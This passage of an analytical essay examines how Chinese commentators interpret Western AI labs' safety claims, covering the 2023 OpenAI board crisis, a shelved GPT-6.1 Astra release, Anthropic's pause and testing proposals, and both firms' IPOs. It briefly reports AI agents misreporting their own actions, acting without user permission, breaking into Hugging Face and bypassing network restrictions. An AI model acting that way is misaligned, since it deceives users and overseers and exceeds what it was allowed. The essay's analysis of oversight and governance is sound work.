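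When the column turns to real labs, She Zongming treats verification as a central difficulty. Satellites can observe missile silos, but labs train their models inside data centres, and a lab that releases nothing new may still be training. To confirm that it had stopped, outsiders would have to check its initial training runs, reinforcement learning (further training by reward), data production, and any use of AI to improve AI. She Zongming still takes the danger seriously, and considers outside evaluators working inside the labs the most valuable idea in Amodei's essay. The column proposes resident inspectors with almost the same access as employees, as in banking supervision. Such inspectors would make a promise easier to verify, though Beijing would still want to know who appointed them and whether it could see their findings.

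## The 2023 crisis at OpenAI as a sign of instability

Inspectors and published rules are of limited use if the people who agreed to them can lose control of the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their full legal authority over the business to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he returned to the job, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

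Observers in China and elsewhere could take the crisis as a sign of commercial instability, meaning that control of a lab shifts with its investors, staff and customers, whatever its charter says. Sincere directors can't prevent this, because the people who provide the research, computing power and money a lab needs can threaten to stop. A government seeking an agreement with such a lab would have to consider who might be running it a year later, as well as whether its current leaders meant what they said.

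### The dismissal and the return

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help fund larger-scale research, and kept control of it. Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, as quoted in Wired's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023). Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, liked the arrangement too. On 10 November its president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company completely controlled by one person. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* explains the remark as praise for OpenAI and a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

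A week later, on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, recounts what followed. Altman's cofounder Greg Brockman quit in protest, and by Monday Microsoft had hired both men to lead a new AI team. More than 500 employees, a number that soon passed 730, threatened to join them unless the board resigned. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted for the dismissal and now said he deeply regretted it. On Tuesday Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever and two other directors lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board.

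Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat credible because they could carry on much the same work together there, instead of scattering to other companies or starting again. If the directors had held out, they would have kept control of a nearly empty company while its former staff built similar models at Microsoft, outside the control of any charity's board. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale was about to let them sell some of their equity.

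### How Chinese commentators explained it

On Chinese social media, people followed the crisis as entertainment. *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns* (2023) collected posts from Weibo and elsewhere. They were selected for English-language readers by Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to People's Daily. Some users joked that Netflix could not have written the plot. One imagined that a time traveller had arranged the dismissal to delay a crucial version of ChatGPT and give humanity more time. Gloomier users saw Altman's return as a victory for commercialisation over a few people who had tried to slow AI down but were powerless against capitalists. Another user suggested, more practically, that the company could not withstand the pressure of employees quitting.

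Chinese writers often called the affair a 宫斗, or "palace fight", after a genre of television drama about scheming at the imperial court. The label draws attention to who betrayed whom, and several commentators tried to explain the affair in other terms.

*World's focus on crisis at OpenAI shows necessity of stronger global governance* (2023), a commentary by a Global Times reporter published the day after Altman's return was announced, contrasts Altman, who sought business opportunities, with Sutskever, who worried about safety and ethics. It argues that capital by nature seeks profit and takes risks, so nobody should be very surprised when a company puts its business first. It accepts that OpenAI may choose its own leaders, but argues that the direction of AI should not be up to the company, to "capitalists in Silicon Valley and Wall Street", or to any single country. It calls for all countries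 to decide together, preferably through the United Nations, and recommends the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched a month earlier.

Distrust of self-regulation was common in the West that week too. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, told Wired that the crisis showed society could not rely on visionary chief executives. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank, said that only governments "can say no to investors". The Europeans were already negotiating a binding law, whereas Global Times did not describe what powers an international institution would have or how it could have made OpenAI's staff accept the board's decision. The commentary ends by urging Chinese companies to develop faster, on the grounds that turmoil at one company matters less when it has several strong competitors. That is true, but more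 competitors would also add to the pressure to put speed before safety.

Lü Guiya (吕归亚), an employee of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, gave a fuller analysis in *OpenAI“宫斗”凸显技术发展岔路口* ("OpenAI's 'palace fight' highlights a fork in the road for the technology", 2023). Writing on the opinion pages of Global Times' Chinese-language site, Lü credited Sutskever with three serious questions: whether AI will overtake human intelligence gradually or suddenly, whether engineers or society should judge when it has happened, and whether people will have any means of control afterwards.

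On the second question, Lü noted that OpenAI had left it to six directors to decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The decision also mattered commercially, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The board had no duty to investors, so it could in principle have denied the company's largest investor access to OpenAI's most valuable product.

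Lü compared this with the early internet, which technical communities governed fairly openly until its commercial value rose and large companies pushed them aside. That precedent suggests that business would take control from engineers at OpenAI too, but Lü was surprised that the engineers themselves disagreed. The staff letter strengthens Lü's point, since most of the people building the technology sided with Altman. If Lü is right about the internet, giving technical experts more authority over AI would not keep it out of commercial hands for long, and might not even delay the change.

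Two scholars interviewed by Global Times compared the crisis with conditions in China. Li Zonghui, of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, thought the two camps at OpenAI were closer than they seemed, because even research that puts safety first needs a great deal of money. Li added that investment capital leads AI research in China, a role that a nongovernmental organisation could not fill. From this perspective, a charity in charge of a frontier lab looks strange from the start, and its defeat is unsurprising.

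Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University said China had avoided a similar controversy because the government had regulated quickly while companies explored the technology. Zhu also thought American AI was concentrated in a few powerful companies, whereas many Chinese firms were closely matched. The claim about regulation is only partly convincing. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applied to services offered to the public and exempted models a company was still developing in-house. They gave the state a say over what Chinese chatbots could tell users, but did not settle who inside a company could stop it from building something dangerous.

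Other writers thought ideas had driven the dismissal. In *OpenAI:效率与安全的艰难抉择* (2023), posted two days after the dismissal, a Chinese blogger admitted first assuming that capital was behind it. A day later, the blogger believed instead that an "anti-capital force" had used the board's rules to defend OpenAI's original mission. The newswire Cailianshe (财联社, or Finance Association) described the dispute between followers and opponents of effective altruism as the "invisible hand" behind the power struggle. These accounts are further exceptions to Irene Zhang's thesis that Chinese analysts overlook sincere belief.

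China Daily's *AI doomsayers blamed in OpenAI's undoing* (2023) is agency copy that quotes American investors and their critics, although its headline seems to side with business. More cynically, Professor Liu Yongmou reportedly suggested that the conflict might have been a high-quality publicity stunt. This comes from GPT-4's summary of Liu's article, which a blogger reproduced in *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, so Liu's own wording may have been more careful. The suggestion is implausible because three directors lost their seats, which would not normally happen in a publicity stunt.

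### Whether the safety structure worked

One argument that OpenAI's governance worked is that the board could remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, without asking investors, who had no formal say. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, complained in interviews about the surprise. Few company boards could have acted so freely against their largest backer. The nonprofit also remained in control afterwards, and Altman at first returned without a seat on its board.

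But the board's power to dismiss Altman meant little, because he was back within five days. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Wired. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit had proved entirely beholden to capitalism. Later directors would also know what had happened to their predecessors. Nadella said Microsoft would never let itself be surprised like that again. The new directors had backgrounds in business and government, whereas the old board had included academics and researchers.

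David Shrier of Imperial College Business School, who has sat on several technology companies' boards, called the episode a colossal failure of governance and partly blamed growth. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in six weeks, which he said was barely enough time to schedule a board meeting. If Shrier is right, a board with more time and staff might have prepared its case, warned the main investor and kept some employees on its side. The directors published almost no evidence for their decision, so employees could easily reject it.

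Ord also thought that if the board had been powerless all along, it was good for people to find out. For a foreign observer, this may be the most useful thing the crisis revealed. Anyone reading OpenAI's charter before November 2023 would have concluded that the directors had final authority, but the crisis made clear that they had it only as long as the staff could not leave together.

How far the episode bears on safety depends on why the board dismissed Sam Altman. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for the last days of the crisis, wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Shear had asked the directors for their reasons but had not taken part in the decision, and he was trying to calm a company in revolt. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, supported his account, finding that the decision came from a breakdown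 in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, who lost her board seat in the crisis, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

These accounts can all be true. A board that depends on its chief executive for information cannot oversee safety if it does not believe what he tells it, even when they do not disagree about a particular model. Still, the denial weakens the story of a business wing defeating a safety wing, which Global Times and Lü both relied on. China Daily had reported the denial on 22 November, before either piece appeared. The case for commercial instability does not depend on why the board acted, because employees and an investor overturned a decision that the charter left to the directors, and they could presumably have done the same to a decision about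 safety.

### The safety team and the restructuring

OpenAI also failed to keep a promise of resources for safety research, though this drew less attention. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

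Wang Huanchao is a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, the think tank of the Chinese internet company Tencent. In *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, an essay that seems to date from 2026, he accepts that Altman's dismissal could be explained as a power struggle. But he argues that the lack of progress on value alignment since then matters more, because it shows that nobody can define human values well enough to engineer them into a machine. Wang had defended value alignment two years earlier and says he has changed his mind. He thinks the labs now practise "alignment theatre", which reassures the public, gives investors a story about compliance and keeps safety-minded staff from leaving for competitors.

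Wang's evidence supports a narrower conclusion. OpenAI closed the team ten months into a planned four years, which shows that the company's priorities changed, but not that the problem has no solution. His translator, Zilan Qian, also found him too harsh on alignment researchers, who she thinks do important work. Wang suggests that companies publish their alignment budgets and computing allocations as they would for a product division, and that the public treat any claim without such figures as marketing. This would address instability directly, because managers can cut a safety team's resources without changing the charter, and outsiders would see the cut only in figures like these.

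The October 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit new powers on paper. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the nonprofit can veto new model releases under agreements with state attorneys general. Two state governments now have a stake in the board's decisions, which had no outside authority behind them in 2023. But the nonprofit also received shares worth about $130 billion, so a veto that hurt the company would cost the nonprofit money too. The agreements also don't stop employees from leaving together.

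Some Chinese coverage of the plan was quite neutral. TMTPost's *OpenAI To Give a $100 Billion Stake to Nonprofit Parent* opened with the size of the stake and the OpenAI chairman's boast that it would make the nonprofit one of the world's best-resourced philanthropic organisations.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who heads its safety systems, said the model was less reliable than its predecessor because it was more often dishonest about what it had and had not done, and sometimes acted without the user's permission, using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so OpenAI was giving up something customers wanted.

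Most Chinese reports treated the cancellation as a problem. *OpenAI推迟模型发布，凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本*, from TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体), came closest to giving its own verdict. Its title describes the decision as showing the competitive cost of AI safety. The article called the decision the latest in a series of safety setbacks at frontier companies and saw a widening gap between the models that labs can build and those they can safely release. It argued that controlling how models behave had become a direct bottleneck. Phoenix's technology desk (凤凰网科技), in *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), saw the cancellation as one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could hold back the whole industry, and noted that large developers rarely drop a model for safety reasons.

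In *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, an article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) placed the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra among OpenAI's other difficulties. The company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and the previous week it had paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its network restrictions. On the day the news of the cancellation broke, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without third-party safeguards.

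A few reports were more open to seeing the cancellation as restraint. Yang Liang (杨亮), in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (2026), noted in DoNews that Altman had agreed with Dario Amodei's call that month for slower development. The state broadcaster's finance channel, as relayed in 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI取消最新模型发布计划* (2026), said only that OpenAI had found safety risks in testing and cancelled the launch. The most favourable judgement appeared on Global Times' Chinese site, 环球网, in *OpenAI因安全隐患“撤回”一个新模型发布计划，AI安全风险再成全球焦点* (2026), but it came from a British academic, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who welcomed the decision and added that an independent regulator should check developers' work. Global Times had made a similar demand for outside oversight in 2023, but Cohn wanted a government-approved regulator and did not mention the United Nations.

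Much of this coverage paraphrased the Wall Street Journal or the BBC, so some of its gloom may come from American or British reporting. Chinese editors mainly contributed the headline and the choice of context. Liu reportedly suggested that the 2023 crisis was a publicity stunt, but none of the reports by TMTPost, Phoenix, Bao, Yang or Global Times' site suggested this about the cancellation.

The cancellation can reasonably be read as restraint, because OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new models and where it competes with Anthropic for programmers' loyalty. However, an assistant that misreports its own actions is also a poor product, and releasing one while a state was asking a court to intervene would have been risky for any company. A lab that cared only about profit might well have made the same choice, so the cancellation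 is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI also kept the underlying model and, as Bao reports, planned to train it further as the basis for later GPT-6 models.

The company's own safety staff and managers made the decision, and nobody had to overrule the chief executive. Bao, Yang, Phoenix and Global Times' site do not mention the nonprofit or its veto. It is still unknown whether the nonprofit could now block a release that Altman, the staff and Microsoft all wanted.

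## Safety as a commercial strategy

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could have been prudence, good business or both. Some Chinese analysts go further about Anthropic, arguing that its warnings about AI mainly serve its valuation, brand and market position. The fullest Chinese versions of this argument are two essays that Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published on 15 and 17 June 2026. Each responds to a proposal Anthropic had made that month, while it was preparing for its initial public offering (IPO).

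### Anthropic's two proposals

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. They reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic also regularly tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The best model in May 2025 made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 the best model made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People still decided which problems to work on, but Clark and Favaro thought this human advantage was shrinking too. If models came to build their successors alone, today's rare misbehaviour could compound until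 people lost control.

Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but it did not ask anyone to stop at once. A pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Anthropic expected to slow down if such checks existed and the other leading labs slowed down too. It argued that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would do little more than change which lab was in front.

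Six days later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory testing in the United States, modelled on aircraft regulation. A qualified third party would assess any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic released draft legislation with the essay and said it intended to back the legislation with substantial money.

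### The case from Fudan

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) begins with the timing of the proposal. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June, published the pause proposal three days later, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The paper argues that a company about to list needs a strong story, and that safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and earns it a higher valuation. It also argues that Anthropic's figures on the danger show investors how advanced its technology is. It adds that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and supported a pause only when his company was worth nearly a trillion dollars.

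They find the same pattern in a year of Anthropic's publicity. The company began publishing reports on criminal misuse of Claude in August 2025. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, to only about 40 organisations. It also set up the Anthropic Institute, which it presents as a public-interest body but funds and directs itself. They see even the company's limits on military use as part of its brand.

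Fudan University's essay on Amodei's proposals, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), argues that a law requiring every developer to test its models would change little for Anthropic but would burden small startups, universities and open-source developers. Anthropic already tests its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has already paid much of the cost of compliance. The essay also argues that Amodei's praise for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and for the state laws Anthropic supported, helps turn a reputation for safety into an asset that investors can price.

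Neither essay accuses Anthropic of lying. The second says that safety claims and commercial interests are "not necessarily in opposition" and can reinforce each other. This concession limits what the essays can show, because most of their evidence is about profit. If a proposal can serve both safety and profit, showing that it is profitable does not show that it is insincere.

### The dates

Anthropic chose both dates, so it could have timed the pause proposal to follow the filing and influence investors. How strongly the timing suggests that motive depends partly on how surprising the coincidence is. The Fudan chronology makes the coincidence less surprising, because it also lists the new institute in March, the restricted release in April, and Clark's forecast in early May that recursive self-improvement was about 60% likely by the end of 2028. A company that makes one prominent statement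 about risk each month will make one within a week of any given date about half the time, whatever its reasons.

The timing was even closer at OpenAI, which announced its own confidential filing and published a proposal for slowing AI development on the same day, 8 June. The proposal, by chief executive Sam Altman and research chief Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Chen Dan of AIX Finance, a Chinese business outlet, reported both in an article on TMTPost four days later. The Fudan essay on the pause mentions OpenAI's filing but not its slowdown proposal. Anyone who takes the timing as proof of Anthropic's motive should conclude the same about OpenAI, although Altman had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

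The pause proposal also came early, in June, if it was meant to influence the share price. Private investors had agreed to the $965 billion valuation before they saw it, and the public could not buy shares until November. Amodei's September essay urging a slowdown came closer to the sale. A week earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported that the company would start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest. But Amodei wrote the essay in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation, and Anthropic did not choose the timing of that resignation.

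### Figures that warn and advertise

The claim that Anthropic's risk data also advertise its products is true, but it is weak evidence of the company's motive. The danger Anthropic describes comes from how capable its models are, so any evidence of the danger would also advertise the models.

Better evidence comes from details that Anthropic included and an advertiser would leave out. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, then said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also thought its staff had overestimated how much the models helped them. A footnote gives a less flattering result from a test of research judgement. When a researcher had already chosen a good next step, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Candour can also be good marketing, so these details count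 only modestly in the company's favour.

The Fudan summary of the paper contains two errors, and both make the warning look more inflated than it was. The first is the claim that Anthropic expected recursive self-improvement to be possible within two years. The paper gives no date, and SiliconANGLE attributed that figure to Clark. The second is the claim that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to match Claude's 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic had said a person would need that long to achieve a fourfold speed-up, and Chen reported this comparison correctly.

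Later evidence supports the core of the warning. In November the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). A company can still issue a true warning out of self-interest, but a commercial motive is less necessary to explain a warning that is true.

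A stronger point for the commercial reading is that Anthropic's tone changed when the danger threatened its own sales. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards. As Fudan University notes, Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic may well have been right about the flaw, but it has now played up one danger and played down another, and both positions suited its business.

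### The missing signature and the new models

Someone could have thought the 2023 letter premature and still supported a pause in 2026, because the technology had changed. According to Anthropic, the longest software tasks its models could complete in March 2024 would have taken a person about four minutes. Two years later, that had risen to 12 hours.

Yao Xu and colleagues had better evidence available. Six months after the letter, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, just over three months before the IPO filing, and in June it proposed a pause that would also bind its competitors. A company dropping an expensive obligation before going public would be expected to act this way, but the sequence also fits Anthropic's own explanation that a lone pause achieves little. Either way, it is some evidence of what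 the company was willing to give up for safety, whereas a missing signature is not. The Fudan University paper lists TIME's report on the withdrawn promise in its references but builds no argument on it.

Many readers found it hypocritical that Anthropic released new models five days after its pause proposal. The headline of Chen's TMTPost article compares the company to the boy who cried wolf and adds that the one calling for a stop is running the fastest (喊停的人，跑得最快). Chen sees Anthropic as both a racing driver and a whistleblower. But the release broke no promise, because Anthropic had offered to slow down only if others did. Chen recognises this and says that each of the company's conditions means that it will not stop alone.

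Chen explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of the collective action problem that Anthropic had cited in February. Each lab does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up in a race neither wanted. Chen's example is competition in coding tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and about a month later Anthropic responded with Opus 4.8 and announced its $65 billion funding round the same day. Chen writes that with so much capital at stake, nobody dares to slow down.

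Unlike the Fudan explanation, this one does not require anyone to be insincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that is terrified of AI and a lab that cares only about money both release the next model, so an observer cannot tell from the June launch which kind Anthropic is. Chen leaves open whether the warning came from conscience or from a leader drawing up the rules for the next stage of the race. *Anthropic CEO’s Bold AI Policy Critique*, from Machine Heart, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, raises nearly the same question in its headline.

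The launch does show that Anthropic gave up nothing when it proposed the pause. The Fudan paper is right that the company expressed only a vague willingness to take part. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met, but it specified none of these, even for itself.

### Who would pay for compulsory testing

A safety test costs roughly the same whoever trained the model, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. This argument is sound and applies to many kinds of regulation, but Amodei's compute threshold weakens it considerably, because universities and most startups train models far smaller than those at the frontier and would not have to test them. Fudan University quotes the threshold but does not consider whom it would exempt.

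Amodei's essay gives no figure for the threshold, so its effect would depend largely on where lawmakers set it. The developers most at risk would be those that can afford to train near the frontier but could not easily absorb the cost of complying. Companies that publish their models' weights would face a further problem because they cannot recall a model that users have already downloaded. Several leading Chinese labs publish their weights, which may be one reason the argument appeals to Chinese readers.

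Anthropic supported testing long before it had a lead to protect. In March 2024, it called for third-party tests of frontier models and, in the same post, discussed the danger of regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to their own advantage (Anthropic, 2024). Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, kept making them as Anthropic caught up, and still makes them now that Anthropic leads.

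Ojha's defence holds for testing in general but doesn't cover everything Amodei now wants. Amodei says that Anthropic concentrated on transparency until recently because binding rules written too early might have missed the real risks, and that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the 2024 California bill. He called for a government power to block releases when Anthropic was a leader in the field. The timing fits both his explanation, that Mythos Preview had by then put the danger beyond doubt, and the one the Fudan paper's argument would suggest, that Anthropic was by then strong enough to bear the burden of the rules.

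### Safety as a moat

Weijin Research (未尽研究), an independent Chinese analysis firm, saw commercial value in Anthropic's safety-first principle before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In a passage ChinaTalk translated, it described the principle as both a moral standard and "a powerful commercial moat", meaning an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. It thought this advantage was especially effective with businesses and governments.

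Weijin's argument is about customers, while the Fudan essays are mostly about investors, and the difference affects how much a reader should trust Anthropic. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, but will stop paying if it does. To keep its advantage over competitors, Anthropic has to make its products safe in ways that customers can notice, so the profit motive is a reason to expect some of its safety work to be genuine. It is a much weaker reason to expect genuine work on dangers that no customer would notice in advance, such as a model that hides its aims. Someone who sees Anthropic's safety work as a commercial strategy could consistently trust the company on data protection and doubt it on loss of control.

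Anthropic soon lost its competitive advantage with government. In February the Pentagon cut Anthropic off because the company would not drop its limits on military use, and Anthropic said this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Restricting Mythos Preview must also have reduced its sales, but only briefly, because within two months Anthropic had widened access to about 150 organisations and put Fable 5 on general sale. Fudan University treats both the Pentagon dispute and the Mythos restriction as brand-building.

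Sacrifices can build a brand, but this explains the Pentagon dispute completely only if Anthropic expected the brand to be worth more than the billions it lost, and the authors give no estimate. A more serious problem is that if they count it as greed when Anthropic takes money and as marketing when it turns money down, nothing the company does could count against the commercial reading, and the reading would not be worth testing.

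### What happened to the stock market listings

If warnings about AI raise companies' valuations, a company would do well to sell shares when alarm is at its height. A company that avoided the stock market at such a time might therefore be evidence against the view that safety is a commercial strategy. September 2026 provided a rough test, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's response had made the danger front-page news.

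On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) calls this the first on-the-record confirmation. Altman's reason was that "everything happening with safety" made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". At face value, this counts against reading safety as a commercial strategy, since alarm about safety seems to have delayed a listing.

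The press had already reported other reasons for waiting. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. That month TMTPost's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* ("OpenAI leans towards waiting until 2027 to list") attributed the delay to volatile markets and the company's unusual structure. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether the industry found it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about its present problems. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a return. The delay therefore fits a different commercial reading, in which safety is a respectable excuse for a business decision.

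Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, though with some difficulty. In early November, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported doubts about whether the company could meet investors in time to list that month. It listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83, passed $111 within minutes and then fell to around $97. Tangermann valued the company at over $1.3 trillion, and the Associated Press put it at $1.75 trillion after the first day. Both figures are well above its May valuation but below the $2 trillion that had once seemed likely.

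The prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is poor evidence of whether the company was sincerely concerned or, as sceptics could argue, advertising its technology. American companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, and leaving this one out after years of public warnings would have exposed the company to lawsuits.

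Anthropic's warnings did not prevent a record sale. It is harder to tell whether they helped, because investors were also weighing a twelvefold rise in revenue in 2025, a loss of $42 billion that year, the debt behind new data centres and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei called for a slowdown only weeks before his company expected to start selling shares, when a chief executive concerned only with its valuation would have had good reason to wait. But less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic delayed its next model and the shares rose. Investors seem to have disliked a general fear of AI but liked a company that appeared to have the danger under control. The evidence therefore supports the Fudan argument, that a reputation for managing risk is an asset with a price, much better than the cruder idea that fear itself sells shares.

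The listing also made Anthropic's safety promises more expensive to keep. At the Nasdaq opening, Amodei said the company would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. Public shareholders can sell if a delay costs them too much, so a long, unprofitable delay would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than any restraint it showed while private.

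### An argument with American sources

Much of the Fudan case comes from the United States. To show that the pause proposal had a cool reception, Fudan University quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who said that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. It also quotes Altman on fear-based marketing. AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's paper a "bait and switch" because its evidence was mostly about faster programming under human supervision. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argued that today's language models understand too little of the physical world to improve themselves in the way Anthropic described. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead or slow its rivals while it developed further.

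Even the argument from timing had appeared in the American press. Fortune (2026), which the Fudan authors cite, mentioned the pause proposal and the coming IPO together in the opening lines of its 5 June report. When Amodei's policy essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance and of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first Fudan essay made versions of both charges five days later.

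A Chinese scholar's agreement with a White House adviser about Anthropic is therefore not independent confirmation. The borrowing also complicates Irene Zhang's account of Chinese suspicion as a habit from the Maoist decades, because Yao Xu and colleagues could have assembled most of this case from two weeks of American news. They themselves added the long chronology and the argument that Anthropic had already borne the burden of compliance.

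The authors examine Anthropic's interests closely but accept its critics' statements with less scrutiny. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and Sacks had publicly argued with Clark over regulation since 2025. Marcus and LeCun disputed how near the danger was, but a company can be wrong about that and still be sincere. Some Americans took the warning seriously. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations called the June paper arguably the most important development in an eventful month for Anthropic.

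### How to tell a strategic lab from a sincere one

Two labs with the same investors, products and rivals could have different motives for promoting safety. One might want to prevent a catastrophe, and the other to profit from seeming to. Both would publish the same warnings, support the same testing law and release new models at the same pace for as long as their rivals did. To tell them apart, an observer needs cases where the safer choice is less profitable.

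The details of a testing law could help show whether a lab supports it out of sincere concern for safety or for commercial advantage. Lawmakers could offer to pay for smaller developers' tests, which would keep the law's safety benefit and remove most of its value as a barrier to competition. A sincere lab should welcome the offer, while a strategic one would probably lobby against it or find technical objections. Such lobbying leaves some public record, which analysts in Beijing can read as easily as those in Washington.

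A lab could also state in advance which test results would make it ready to join a pause, and name an outside body to decide when its models had reached them. This would not oblige it to stop alone. A lab that meant what Anthropic wrote in June would give up little by doing this, but a lab that took the same position for strategic reasons would lose the freedom to say later that it was too early to pause.

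The clearest evidence for or against the commercial reading would come if Anthropic lost its lead. A pause tends to preserve the existing order, so it benefits whoever is ahead. If Anthropic fell behind and still argued for a pause, its position would be hard to explain as commercial strategy. If it stopped arguing for one, the Fudan argument would be much stronger than it was in June.

Restraint that a lab does not announce would also be informative, because it cannot raise the share price. Outsiders usually learn of it only from evaluators or former employees. Coxon, who left Anthropic as a critic and had no obvious reason to flatter it, wrote in a resignation post quoted by Estrada that AI developers sincerely believe their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. This is good evidence that the fear is not only marketing. But Coxon's complaint was that they were building AI anyway, so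 a foreign government could accept that Anthropic's staff are sincere and still not know what the company will do.

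## Company limits against state power

A foreign government might believe that a lab's staff are sincere and still doubt their promises, because the lab answers to its own government. Many Chinese commentators think that a company's ethical limits give way once the state wants its technology. Two events in 2026 tested this view. In February, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models.

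### The two uses Anthropic refused

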